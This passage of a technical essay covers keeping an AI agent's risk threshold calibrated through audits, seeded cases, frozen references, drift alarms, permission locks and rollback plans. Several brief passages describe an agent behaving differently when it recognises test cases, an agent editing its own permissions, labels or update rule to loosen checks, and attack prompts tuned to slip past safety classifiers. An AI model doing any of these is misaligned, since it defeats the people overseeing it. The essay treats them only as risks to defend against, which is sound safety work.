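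Freezing only the poorly informed direction would not protect new users, because movement along the well-informed direction raised their threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 in the earlier example. Using two separate thresholds avoids this problem. The matrix is then diagonal, its eigenvalues are the two counts, 594 and 6, and the company can freeze the new users' threshold while the other keeps adapting.

Freezing the threshold doesn't reveal whether its value is wrong, and the freeze comes late when the only labels come from escalations. At τ = 0.7, reviewers still label 10 harmful actions a day, which keeps the three-day total above 25. A threshold that rises because nobody reports misses would therefore freeze only after misses had doubled. To catch that fault, the agent needs labels from the actions it lets through.

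### Learning only from random audits

An algorithm that Skalse and colleagues published in August 2026 gets all its labels this way. They call it OCPQ, for online conformal prediction with queries. For each case it either gives an answer, in the form of a prediction set, or asks for the true label, but never both. It therefore never learns whether any answer it gave was right. It works as follows:

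1. The designer lists K candidate thresholds and gives each a running score of 0.
2. When a case arrives, the algorithm requests the true label with probability ε. A person or a stronger model then handles the case.
3. After a request, the algorithm works out the reward R that each candidate would have earned. A candidate whose prediction set would have left out the true label earns 0. Any other earns 1 − m(1 − β), where m is its strictness from 0 to 1 and β is a number that the designer chooses. The algorithm adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to the candidate's score.
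4. If it makes no request, the algorithm picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(γ × score), and applies it. It then adds 1 to every score. (The constant γ sets the speed of learning.)

Dividing by ε compensates for the cases that nobody checked. On average, a candidate's score changes in each round by

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (1 − (1 − R)/ε) = R

which is exactly the reward it would have earned, even though the algorithm sees that reward only occasionally. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.9, a candidate that would have missed an audited case loses 99 points. One of medium strictness that would have got it right loses 4, and the most permissive one gains 1 if it would have got it right.

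Suppose an audit reveals that one of the agent's actions, with a score of 0.6, was harmful. The candidates τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 would have escalated it and τ = 0.7 would have missed it, so a single label updates all three. Unaudited cases don't affect the choice of threshold, because they add 1 to every candidate's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is an advantage over ACI, in which every action without a recorded miss loosens the threshold.

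Skalse and colleagues recommend ε = T^(−1/3) for T cases, and γ = T^(−2/3)·√(ln K). The expected share of cases that the algorithm gets right is then at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / T^(1/3)

They count every request as a failure in this formula, so the algorithm can't improve its result by asking all the time.

The request rate is 1% for a million cases. With 32 candidates, the guaranteed share is 4.7 percentage points below β, or 3.7 points if requests don't count as failures. This guarantee is far too weak for the example company, which tolerates misses in 0.5% of actions. The shortfall would shrink to half a point only after about 840 million cases, which would take the company some 2,300 years. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since Skalse and colleagues prove that no method's worst-case losses can grow more slowly than T^(2/3) in this setting.

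Delayed labels weaken the guarantee further. If labels arrive up to n cases late, Skalse and colleagues run n copies of the algorithm in turn, which multiplies the bound on the losses by n^(1/3). If a reviewer takes two days and 2,000 cases arrive in that time, the bound is 12.6 times as large.

The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who prepares the sequence knowing the classifier, the algorithm and the target, but not one who changes later cases in response to what the algorithm does. An agent's users react to what it does, as in the earlier example of successful fraud prompting further attempts.

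### The test on rewritten safety prompts

In practice OCPQ did much better than its bound. Skalse and colleagues tested it on the WildGuardMix dataset as a monitor for prompts to a language model. The monitor had to classify each prompt as "safe" or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained a small classifier on 10,719 ordinary prompts and ran the monitor on 8,584 other ordinary prompts and, separately, on 6,404 adversarial ones, which people might use to disguise a harmful request. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on adversarial ones.

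OCPQ requested labels for about 4.9% of the ordinary prompts and 5.4% of the adversarial ones, or roughly 420 and 345 labels. The results on adversarial prompts with β = 0.75 were:

| Candidate thresholds | Prompts whose set contained the right class | Guaranteed minimum | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 54% | 5.75 classes |
| 64 | 72.1% | 48% | 2.99 classes |

Using more than 64 candidates made little difference. Skalse and colleagues also ran ACI, which used the label of every prompt. ACI gave smaller sets for the same success rate, but they describe the gap as surprisingly small, given that the other method used only about a twentieth of the labels.

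These results are encouraging about how few labels a threshold needs, but they have limits. When a set of three classes includes both "safe" and a risk, someone must still decide whether to answer the prompt. The experiment did not measure how many harmful prompts got through. The adversarial prompts also came as a separate stream in random order, so the experiment did not test the monitor on a sudden switch from ordinary to disguised requests. In image tests with a sudden switch, OCPQ's success rate fell but soon recovered.

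### What 10,000 audits can find

Auditing 1% of a million decisions means 10,000 audits. For the example company, this is 10 a day for almost three years, which would take half an hour a day at three minutes each. That workload is manageable, but serious harm may be so rare that the audits miss it. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, the million decisions include 100 harmful ones. The audits would find one of these on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

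Mistakes by the auditors make this worse. If they recognise every harmful case but wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, they will flag about 101 cases, of which only one is harmful. If the true rate of harm doubled, the expected number of flags would rise from 101 to 102, a change too small to detect given chance variation of about 10. A second reviewer should therefore check every flagged case before it can affect τ.

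The company can find more by auditing risky cases more often. Suppose a detector flags 50,000 of the million cases, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The detector might be the agent's own risk score, with a flag for anything just below τ. To estimate the total number of harmful cases, the company again divides each find by its probability of an audit:

| Audits of flagged cases | Audits of other cases | Harmful cases found | Each flagged find counts as | Each other find counts as | Estimated total |
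|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 ± 99 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 10 | 190 | 100 ± 67 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 16 | 5 | – | 80 ± 18 |

Splitting audits evenly between flagged and unflagged cases finds eight times as many harmful cases as uniform auditing and reduces the standard error by a third. Auditing only the flagged cases leaves the other 20 harmful cases out of the estimate, although it appears to be the most precise option. The estimate would stay at 80 even if attackers learned to avoid the detector and the number of unflagged harmful cases rose to 500.

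That kind of attacker explains why Skalse and colleagues find no worst-case benefit in varying the audit rate. When case t has the probability qₜ of an audit, their bound on the losses becomes

(ln K)/γ + Σqₜ + γ·Σ(1/qₜ)

Because a fixed budget determines Σqₜ, the last sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the example, it is 100 million for uniform auditing and 181 million for the even split, because each unflagged case now contributes 190. An adversary would put the harm in rarely audited cases.

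The result concerns an upper bound and the worst possible sequence, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that varying the audit rate can help in practice. If an agent's users mostly make honest mistakes, auditing flagged cases more often is clearly worthwhile. But if attackers can lower their own risk scores, a company should spread a good part of its audit budget uniformly across all cases.

Whatever audit rates the company chooses, the software has to log the probability of each audit at the time, because nobody can reconstruct the weights later. *Careful Judge* uses such a log to calibrate its threshold. In addition to the cases that the threshold escalates, a separate random draw sends some cases to a human, and the system records the probability of the draw. If the threshold alone selected the cases, it would determine the data used to calibrate it.

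If cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the humans are always right, this design keeps the probability of a wrong decision below the tolerance at every step, not just on average. In tests on driving, hate speech, robotics and workplace hazards, it also needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the alternatives. On the workplace videos, with a tolerance of 5%, people decided 21.7% of cases under this design, compared with 57.1% under a method that calibrated the model's confidence without correcting the model. At 21.7%, the example agent would still escalate 217 times a day, about as often as at τ = 0.3.

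### How quickly audits can taper off

Auditing at a constant rate seems wasteful once τ has settled. Control engineers have the same complaint about permanent probing signals. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) notes that these signals worsen tracking, increase control effort and serve no purpose after the parameters have converged. It proposes a signal that fades, but no faster than the parameters converge. Similarly, OCPQ's request rate and the shortfall in its guarantee both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3). It would audit 10% of cases in a run of 1,000 and 1% in a run of a million.

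The audit rate should depend on the number of labelled harmful cases in the window, and it should return to its starting value whenever the vendor replaces the scorer. Earlier self-regulating schemes set the strength of the probing signal from recent tracking and prediction errors. Setting the audit rate from recorded misses in the same way would be a mistake for a safety threshold. Recorded misses are few in a quiet period but also when nobody reports them, so the company would cut its audits just when it needed them.

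Audits also take reviewers' attention away from escalations. Ten audits a day add a sixth to the workload of reviewers who already handle 60 escalations a day. Nearly all the audited cases will be harmless, so checking them may worsen the fatigue that makes approvals unreliable. It is probably better to give audits to different people.

OCPQ requests audits before the decision, so a reviewer can stop a harmful action, but every audited action has to wait. An audit after the action avoids this delay but can't stop the action, so it is better suited to actions the company can reverse, such as adding a calendar entry, than to payments.

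### Seeded cases

Seeded cases make rare harms easier to test for. Random audits need 10,000 reviews, on average, to find one case of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, but the company can write 100 such cases in a week and measure, to within about 5 percentage points, the share that τ stops. It can also write cases for new users or for kinds of fraud it has never seen. The software must block a seeded action before it takes effect, as with the planted cases that test reviewers.

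Meta already tests its reviewers this way. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how the company checks the people and language models that grade conversations between businesses' AI agents and customers. Reviewers receive unannounced test cases with known answers in their normal queue, and the results of fortnightly tests led Meta to reassign reviewers more than 70 times.

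Luo and Gao also report audits of live conversations that score graders by the share of real faults they catch minus the share of sound conversations they wrongly mark as faulty. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. One set of automated graders had been in use for over a year, and each component looked acceptable by its own measures. In its first independent audit, the set scored −0.022 at detecting failures that were the agent's fault. After repeated revisions, it reached 0.55. Guidelines, training and audit samples changed over the same period, so the improvement can't be credited to the audits alone.

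Later in the study, the human reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit labels. Luo and Gao treat this as a sign that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not as proof that their labels were perfect. An auditor of the example agent should likewise judge an action without seeing its score or what the agent did with it.

The main weakness of seeded cases is that they may not resemble real ones. Suppose the company's invented frauds are a little too obvious and score 0.2 higher than real frauds. At τ = 0.7, the agent would then stop 75% of the seeded cases but only 50% of the real ones. A rule that learned from the seeded cases would set τ 0.2 too high. It is safer to let a missed seeded case lower τ but never to let a caught one raise it.

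Realism is hard to achieve even with care. Meta also uses a language model to play the customer, working from the requests in a real conversation. Luo and Gao require evidence that the simulated customer expresses all of the original requests and adds none, because a fluent imitation that changes the task can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Even then, they don't assume that simulated customers are equivalent to real ones. Cases adapted from the company's own past misses are probably the best starting point.

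The system may also behave differently when tested, even without any intention to deceive. Seeded cases may share a supplier that appears in no real request, or always arrive at nine in the morning, and an agent that keeps notes could learn that requests with these features get blocked. It might then refuse them reliably without becoming more careful with real ones. Keeping seeded cases out of the agent's memory and training data reduces this risk, but a capable model might still recognise an artificial case the first time it sees one.

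Random audits of real traffic are much harder for the agent to recognise if the software selects actions for audit only after the agent has proposed them. They also help check the seeded cases. If the agent stops 90% of seeded harmful actions but audits suggest that it stops only half of the real ones, either the seeded cases are too easy or the agent treats them differently. This comparison is slow, though, because with ten uniform audits a day among the 940 actions that the agent lets through at τ = 0.5, the company would find a miss about once every 19 days.

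### Learning from a stored record

Labels this expensive are worth using more than once. In concurrent learning, an adaptive controller corrects its estimates with stored measurements as well as current ones. *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without persistency of excitation* (2010) proves that sufficiently varied stored data can replace the requirement that inputs keep varying forever. In simplified form, the update is

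dθ̂/dt = ηeφ + η Σ eⱼφⱼ

where eⱼ is the error that the present estimate θ̂ would make on stored measurement j, and φⱼ is the regressor at that time.

The heated room shows why this works. Once the temperature has settled, the estimates 5 and 10 fit the data as well as the correct values 1 and 2. But suppose the controller has stored a measurement from the warm-up, when the room was at outdoor temperature, the heater's power was 1 and the temperature rose by 2 degrees an hour. The wrong estimates predict a rise of 10 degrees an hour, which is 8 too high. The controller keeps using this error to correct the estimates, however long the room stays at a constant temperature.

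The stored regressors must include as many linearly independent vectors as there are unknown parameters. Chowdhary and Johnson stress in *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning* that engineers can check this while the system runs, whereas persistent excitation depends on future inputs. Convergence speed is proportional to the smallest singular value of Σφⱼφⱼᵀ, so they use this value to decide which measurements to keep. When the store is full, their algorithm tries the new measurement in place of each old one and makes the best swap only if it raises the smallest singular value. *Adaptive Observer of Nonlinear One-Sided Lipschitz Systems Using Estimated State Regressors* (2026) applies a similar test to the smallest eigenvalue.

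They compared ways of filling the store in a 40-second simulation of an aircraft that tends to roll from side to side:

| Stored data | Smallest singular value at the end | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Stopped changing, at wrong values, once the aircraft was steady |
| Kept permanently once recorded | 0.0265 | Still some way from correct |
| Newest replaces oldest | 0.0980 | Closer |
| Swapped only if the smallest singular value rises | 0.3519 | Correct within 20 seconds |

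For the agent, the equivalent is a file of labelled harmful actions chosen for variety. With 50 from new users and 50 from experienced ones, the smallest eigenvalue is about 19, compared with 3 for the 600 harmful actions of an ordinary month. The company can also require that τ would stop, say, 75% of the harmful actions on file, instead of targeting a miss rate in current traffic. That share stays the same when no harmful actions arrive, so a quiet period no longer pushes τ upwards.

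However, if the file were filled only from escalations, the threshold would drift upward again. At τ = 0.5, the file would contain only harmful actions that score 0.5 or more, and τ could rise to about 0.65 before a quarter of them fell below it. The next additions would all score at least 0.65, so τ could rise again. The file must also include harmful actions that audits found below the threshold, weighted to correct for how rarely the company audited there.

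The greater weakness of stored data is that they describe the past. Chowdhary and Johnson say that the controller must start again with an empty store if a change in the system has made the old data inapplicable. Unlike an aircraft's controller, an agent can avoid this when the vendor replaces the scoring model. The company can run the stored actions through the new model and keep their labels, provided that it stored the actions themselves and not just their scores. The right τ is then available on the first day, even in a quiet period, which none of the corrections to the update rule could achieve. Rescoring doesn't help if criminals switch to a new kind of fraud or the company enters a new business.

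After such a change, the system needs varied live data again. *Concurrent learning for parameter estimation using dynamic state-derivative estimators* (2015) describes a method that deletes stored data when they contain large errors. Its guarantee holds only if enough new data arrive to refill the store after each deletion, which persistent excitation would ensure. In the example company, new users propose a harmful action about once every five days, so collecting 25 such actions would take at least four months.

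A less drastic option is directional forgetting, which discounts old information mainly where new data can replace it. Lee, Shin and Tsourdos (2019) prove in *Concurrent learning adaptive control with directional forgetting* that a controller of this kind can remain stable while the true parameters change, without persistent excitation. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) uses it in place of stored measurements and deletions, to keep the estimates bounded and responsive. The agent's records of experienced users would be replaced within weeks, but its records of new users might be years old, and the method would not reveal whether they were still correct. The company would need a separate alarm for changed traffic to know when to discard them.

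## Fixing limits and references the learner cannot change

A company that discards old records when its traffic changes needs a way to detect the change. An adaptive threshold does this poorly because it adjusts to new conditions and keeps the recorded error near its target. The company may also want some limits to hold even when the threshold has learned something wrong. Both needs require parts of the system that learning cannot alter. Some are limits on actions, and others are frozen references, such as a stored threshold or score distribution, that people can compare with the system's present behaviour.

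### Safety without correct estimates

Control engineers can enforce a limit while a controller is still learning. They use a control barrier function, h, which measures how far a system is from danger. It is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. For example, suppose a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. Then h = d − 1.8v, where d is the distance in metres and v the speed in metres per second. A filter checks each command from the cruise control and changes it only if it would violate

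dh/dt ≥ −h

A car 10 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 10 metres per second, but a car 1 metre away may approach it at only 1 metre per second. The car can keep getting closer to the limit but never crosses it.

To calculate dh/dt, the filter needs a model of how air drag and rolling resistance slow the car. A robust controller uses the worst possible values, which makes it overly conservative. An adaptive controller estimates the actual values, but a wrong estimate near the edge of the safe set could let the car cross it.

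*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) removes this danger by changing how the controller learns. The update rule still corrects prediction errors, but it also has a term proportional to 1/(h(1 + h)) that shifts the estimates to make the controller more cautious. For the car, this term lowers the estimated drag, so the controller brakes harder. The term is 1,000 times as large at a margin of h = 0.1 metres as at 10 metres.

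With this rule, a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it, even if the inputs lack variety and the estimates stay wrong. The proof tracks the sum of three quantities: a measure of how far the system is from its goal, the squared error of the estimates, and −ln(h/(1 + h)). The logarithmic term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the sum would be infinite at the edge of the safe set. But the update rule limits how fast the sum can grow, even if the estimates never improve, so the sum is finite at any finite time and the system cannot reach the edge.

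In a cruise-control simulation, the car ahead changed speed three times, too little variety for the adaptive controller to learn the three resistance coefficients. Its estimates stayed wrong, but its margin never fell below 0.17 metres. A robust controller kept a margin of at least 2.81 metres. In another simulation, a drone had to fly through a 0.4-metre gap in an unknown wind. The robust controller stopped in front of the gap, while the adaptive one flew through with 4 centimetres to spare. Kamaldar has not yet tested the method on hardware, where delays and sensor noise could use up margins this small.

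### Why "harmful" does not define a safe set

The theorem assumes the designer can calculate h from measurements. The unknown parameters must be constant, lie within a known bound and enter the model linearly. The controller must be able to influence dh/dt directly. The theorem also assumes no limit on how strongly the controller can act, although real brakes have limited force.

An agent can meet such conditions for a few simple limits. If the example company allows $5,000 of payments a day, h is the amount left. The software can check the size of each payment before it goes out and block any that exceeds h, so a plain limit is enough without a theorem. The same is true of limits on how many files the agent may delete or how many people it may email.

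Harmful requests are different because no formula gives a request's distance from harm. Setting h = 0.5 − score only defines "safe" as a risk score below 0.5. The agent at τ = 0.5 already follows that rule and still misses 5 harmful actions a day. Nobody has a linear model of harm. The unknowns also include what attackers will try next, which is neither constant nor within any known bound.

An agent can also jump from safe to unsafe in one step, for example by proposing a disastrous payment straight after a thousand harmless ones. A car has to pass through a margin of 5 metres before it reaches 1 metre, so the filter has time to react. But a car cannot stop instantly, whereas an agent can always decline to act. For an agent, it is therefore more practical to put a fixed check in front of certain actions than to steer away from a boundary.

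### A gate between the learner and the live system

A fixed check can also screen what the system learns before the system uses it. In *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), Ng and Kim wanted to use complex learning algorithms whose stability nobody could prove. Their monitor examines every controller the algorithm proposes and either accepts it or keeps the last one it accepted. They proved that the system remains stable whatever the learning algorithm does, provided the system is linear, its equations are known and the initial controller is stable.

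The monitor cannot ensure stability by checking each controller separately. In an example from Ng and Kim, two controllers are each stable when used alone, but alternating between them at every step makes a disturbance grow about a hundredfold every two steps. The monitor therefore checks whether disturbances would shrink over a whole sequence of steps that includes recent controllers and the proposed one. In a simulation of this example, it allowed a switch only about once every 140 steps, and the system stayed stable.

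They also simulated a Boeing 747 with a learning algorithm that estimated the variance of its sensor noise. Occasionally an estimate overshot and became negative, which is impossible for a variance. The design software then produced a controller that ignored all the sensors, and the aircraft went into growing oscillations. The monitor rejected the faulty controllers and kept the aircraft stable, although nobody had programmed it to detect this bug.

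The example company could put a similar gate between the update rule and the live threshold. No equation predicts the agent's behaviour, so the gate would run a stored set of labelled actions through the proposed settings and count the misses. It should compare that count with a frozen reference instead of the settings now in use. If the gate accepted any change that added no more than one miss a day to the current number, ten increases of 0.02 would each pass, together raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 and doubling the misses. A gate that allowed one extra miss a day relative to the original threshold would stop τ at about 0.55.

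The gate also has to test settings together. A rule that lets the agent read any file may be harmless on its own, and so may a rule that lets it email any supplier, but an agent with both can send confidential files to a supplier without asking anyone.

### Fixed limits for the example agent

The most useful fixed limit is a list of action classes that the agent always escalates, whatever their score. For example, suppose 10 actions a day are payments to bank accounts the company has never used, and 4 of them are harmful. At τ = 0.5 the agent already stops 3 of those 4, so always escalating the class adds at most 7 escalations a day and reduces daily misses from 5 to 4. The benefit is greater if τ drifts above 1. The agent then misses 16 harmful actions a day instead of 20, because it still stops the 4 in the class the company chose.

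The software should recognise these classes from facts, such as which tool is in use or whether the account is on file. If a model decides whether a payment is "unusual", the list depends on another threshold that can drift. The payment system should enforce the rule, since an agent that can run arbitrary programs may find another way to send money. How well escalation protects the company also depends on how well its reviewers judge the requests. For the most damaging classes, the company could require two people to approve the action, or ban it.

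*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working platform with such limits, where coding agents write and run scientific computations on shared computers. Each agent works under its user's own account, so it has no privileges that the user lacks. It can freely edit files in the user's project folders, but submitting a computation always requires confirmation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

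Writing anywhere else in the user's home directory also requires confirmation, because the agent could otherwise change its own permissions by editing its configuration or the user's shell profile, a file of commands that runs whenever a terminal opens. Since a tired user might approve such a change, the example company should deny the agent's account any write access to its permission settings. It should also block writes to the update rule, the list of classes, the labels and the frozen references, because an agent that can delete recorded misses, for example, can raise τ without editing it directly.

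Another safeguard lets τ fall automatically but requires a person's approval before it rises. This one-way adaptation prevents drift in quiet periods and, like a cap, preserves the ACI bound on misses. However, chance variation gradually makes the threshold stricter, as it does with a wide dead zone. With α = 0.005, η = 0.002 and one update a day, τ falls by about 0.04 in the first month even if nothing has changed. That adds about 30 escalations a day, so someone needs to regularly consider raising τ. A monthly review is probably better than a daily one, because daily approval could become a habit.

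Automatic tightening is also risky because someone who files false reports of harm could lower τ until reviewers have more cases than they can handle, which increases harm in Turan's model. The company should therefore set a maximum number of escalations a day. If the agent reaches it, suspending some kinds of work is safer than sending tired reviewers more cases.

A person who approves a higher threshold needs evidence, a principle Thareja and colleagues state as "autonomy must follow evidence". They intend to keep submissions under human approval until records show that agents can handle them reliably without correction. After a user re-runs a failed computation, their platform prompts the user to report whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. The team had not yet collected any answers, and the platform's users had mainly been its developers, so the platform illustrates the design but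 doesn't show how well it works.

### How adaptation hides a change

Fixed limits reduce the damage from a wrong threshold, but someone still has to notice that it is wrong. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, show how adaptation can make this harder. They used a language model to answer multiple-choice questions with ten options, drawing on retrieved documents. The system returned a set of plausible options, and a miss was a set without the right answer. They compared an adaptive threshold, which aimed for 10% misses, with a fixed one on the same scores, then concentrated the questions on one subject:

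| Questions after the change | Misses, adaptive threshold | Misses, fixed threshold | Alarm on the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | 10.1% | 12.6% | Silent |
| Business | 9.7% | 6.7% | Silent |
| Computer science | 10.2% | 23.6% | Goes off |
| Philosophy | 10.7% | 48.6% | Goes off |

The adaptive threshold worked as designed, but an operator who monitored only its miss rate would have seen almost no difference between ordinary questions and philosophy questions, where the fixed threshold had a miss rate of nearly half. The average size of the adaptive sets also barely changed, from 8.84 options to 8.89. Sets that large have little practical use, so the test is better evidence about monitoring than about question answering.

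The example agent's adjustments can hide a change in the same way. Suppose its target is 10 misses a day, τ is 0.7, and harmful actions triple from 20 to 60 a day. ACI lowers τ to about 0.39 and misses return to 10, but escalations rise from 20 to about 175 a day, so the reviewers would notice. If a vendor's update instead lowers every score by 0.2, ACI lowers τ by 0.2 as well, and both misses and escalations return to their old levels. The change is then visible only in the record of τ.

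A simple remedy is to keep a frozen threshold running in the background. It controls nothing, but the software records what the threshold would have done with each action. When harmful actions triple, a frozen threshold of 0.7 would miss 30 a day, so the company sees the change immediately. The company can count these misses because reviewers now label the actions that score between 0.39 and 0.7.

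Those labels are missing if the live threshold has become more permissive than the frozen one. With the live threshold τ at 0.7 and the frozen one at 0.5, the agent carries out 40 actions a day that the frozen threshold would have stopped, and five of them are harmful. Auditing these 40 actions is an obvious use for part of the audit budget.

### An alarm that people can check every day

Someone who tests for excess misses every day will eventually get a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 days is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo avoid this with an alarm based on betting. A fictitious gambler starts with wealth W = 1 and bets on every case that the miss rate is above an allowance b. After each case, W becomes

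W × (1 + λ(m − b))

where m is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen in advance. While the true miss rate is no higher than b, the gambler cannot expect to gain. The chance that W ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often people look.

For the example agent, let b be 0.005 and λ be 1. A miss under the frozen threshold nearly doubles W, and every other action reduces it by 0.5%. If misses rise from 5 to 10 a day, W grows about sevenfold each day and passes 100 on the third day. This assumes that somebody finds every miss. Cases that the company has decided in advance not to label get no bet.

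This simple version has a weakness similar to ACI's behaviour in a quiet period. On an ordinary day with 5 misses, W falls to about a fifth of its value. After 100 such days, W is so small that the alarm would take about 80 days to go off if misses doubled. Dubey and Huo solve this by dividing the initial stake among many bets that start at different times. In one of their tests, this version detected 99.8% of harmful changes that followed 50,000 uneventful questions.

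They also advise against restarting the bets whenever the system changes. In a simulation with a change every 100 questions, misses exceeded the allowance by 4 percentage points. An alarm that never restarted detected the excess in 99.9% of runs. Two versions that restarted after every change, and divided the permitted false alarms among the restarts, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5% of runs. A company that updates its agent every week could lose most of its evidence if it restarted the bets after each update.

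### Comparing scores with a frozen distribution

Betting on misses requires labels, but the agent's scores are available at once. The company can store the scores from a period when the system worked well and compare recent scores with them. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of |F(x) − F₀(x)|

F(x) is the share of recent scores at or below x, and F₀(x) is the same share in the frozen reference. In the running example, about 78% of actions score below 0.3. After the update that lowers every score by 0.2, 94% do, so D is at least 0.16. A gap that large is hard to distinguish from chance in a window of 100 actions but obvious in a day's 1,000 actions.

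*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the frozen reference. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

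The alarm eventually went off in all 800 runs, but 13.2% of them did not count as successes because it went off too early or also went off on the unchanged stream. The change it had to detect was large, since most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless. The experiment measured how quickly the method detects a change in scores, not whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

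Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation for one classifier, the new prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before a window of recent scores detected them in at least 80% of runs. This method would probably miss a rise in harmful actions from 2% to 6% of the example agent's traffic, which is only 4 percentage points. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. But Leong got conflicting results for CUSUM on varied harmless traffic, with false alarms on every stream in one run and on 6.6% in another.

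Varied traffic also affected the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm, whose false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including computer code and creative writing. Resetting the alarm level on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. A reference drawn only from the company's accountants would probably cause the same problem once other departments started using the agent.

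An attack that produces normal-looking scores may not trigger the alarm. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with endings that an attacker had optimised to make one classifier rate them as safe. That classifier's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs, partly because there were few prompts and partly because most of the attacks scored about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which is replaced with more recent scores over time, to avoid alarms about harmless drift. This brings back masking. If scores fall by 0.01 a week and the reference moves with them, no comparison shows a large gap, even though scores have fallen by 0.2 after 20 weeks. A company can use a rolling reference for daily alarms, but it should also keep the original reference and let only a person replace it.

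No single reference detects every fault:

| Change | Misses under the live threshold | Frozen threshold | Frozen score distribution | Frozen test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ rises in a quiet period | No sign | τ is far above it | Little or no sign | The agent stops fewer |
| The vendor's new scorer gives lower scores | Rise until τ adapts | Misses rise | Large gap | The agent stops fewer until τ adapts |
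| Harmful actions triple | Rise until τ adapts | Misses rise | Gap of at most about 0.04 | No sign |
| Attackers learn to get low scores | Rise if someone reports them | Misses rise if someone reports them | Often no sign | No sign |

The last row is the reason to keep auditing actions that score below the threshold, even when every alarm is silent.

### What to store for a rollback

When an alarm turns out to be justified, the company needs an earlier version to return to, and restoring τ alone is not enough. Suppose a vendor's update lowered all scores by 0.2 and τ correctly adapted from 0.5 to 0.3. If an engineer then resets τ to 0.5 but leaves the new scorer in place, misses double from 5 to 10 a day. The company should therefore store each approved version as a unit that includes the threshold, the scorer version, the update rule's settings, the permission rules and the agent's memory.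 If the threshold is in a model's weights, the company has to store the weights too.

If a vendor withdraws the old scorer, the company can rescore its stored actions with the new one to find an equivalent threshold. It also needs a fallback for the hours this takes, such as a strict threshold with fewer kinds of work permitted so that reviewers can keep up.

A rollback doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If τ was at 0.7 for 30 days and the approved value was 0.5, the agent carried out about 1,200 actions it should have escalated, and about 150 of them were harmful. Checking all 1,200 at three minutes each would take 60 hours. The company could start with payments and other actions it may still be able to reverse.

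The labels from that period need checking as well. If careless approvals caused the drift, an update rule that restarts with the same approvals will repeat it. The simplest solution is to exclude all labels since the last audit that found them reliable.

### What triggers a rollback and who decides

The response should depend on how reliable the alarm is and how much the response costs. Stopping further increases in τ is cheap, so even a noisy alarm can do it automatically. Restoring an earlier version disrupts work and needs stronger evidence. A possible plan for the example company is:

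| Trigger | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor announces a new scorer | The old scorer stays in use while the new one runs on stored actions | The person responsible for losses |
| Recent scores differ from the frozen distribution | τ cannot rise | An engineer, who looks for a harmless cause |
| The betting alarm on the frozen threshold goes off | τ cannot rise, and audits increase | The person responsible for losses |
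| The agent stops clearly fewer of the frozen harmful test cases | The last approved version returns, if it stops more of them | The person responsible for losses |
| Too few stored cases resemble current traffic | τ cannot rise | An engineer, who arranges new labels |
| The agent tries to change a protected setting | The agent stops work | The person responsible for security |

A measure from *ToolChain-CRC* can supply the trigger for too few similar cases. The method gives each stored run a weight w according to how closely it resembles current traffic, then calculates an effective sample size:

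n = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the company has 1,000 stored runs but only 10 resemble current traffic, and those 10 have equal weights while the rest have almost none, n is about 10. A threshold based on so few relevant runs is fragile.

The person responsible for losses should not be someone whose performance depends on keeping escalations low. In a small company, the owner may be the person responsible for losses. The plan should name a deputy in case an attack comes during a holiday. Neither the agent nor the update rule should be able to cancel an alarm.

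Before adaptation resumes, the company has to evaluate the version it wants to use. Dubey and Huo recommend choosing the new version before collecting fresh labelled cases to set its threshold. They tested this by replacing a model with a weaker one. When they set the threshold with fresh scores from the new model, it missed 9.9% of answers on average, close to the 10% target, compared with 16.4% when they used the old model's scores.

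Fresh cases are necessary because a version may win a comparison on one set of cases partly by luck. For the same reason, failed evaluations must count. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test, and the team repeats the test with new cases until it passes, it has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. Dubey and Huo therefore set a total error budget in advance and count every attempt against it, including those whose results nobody uses.

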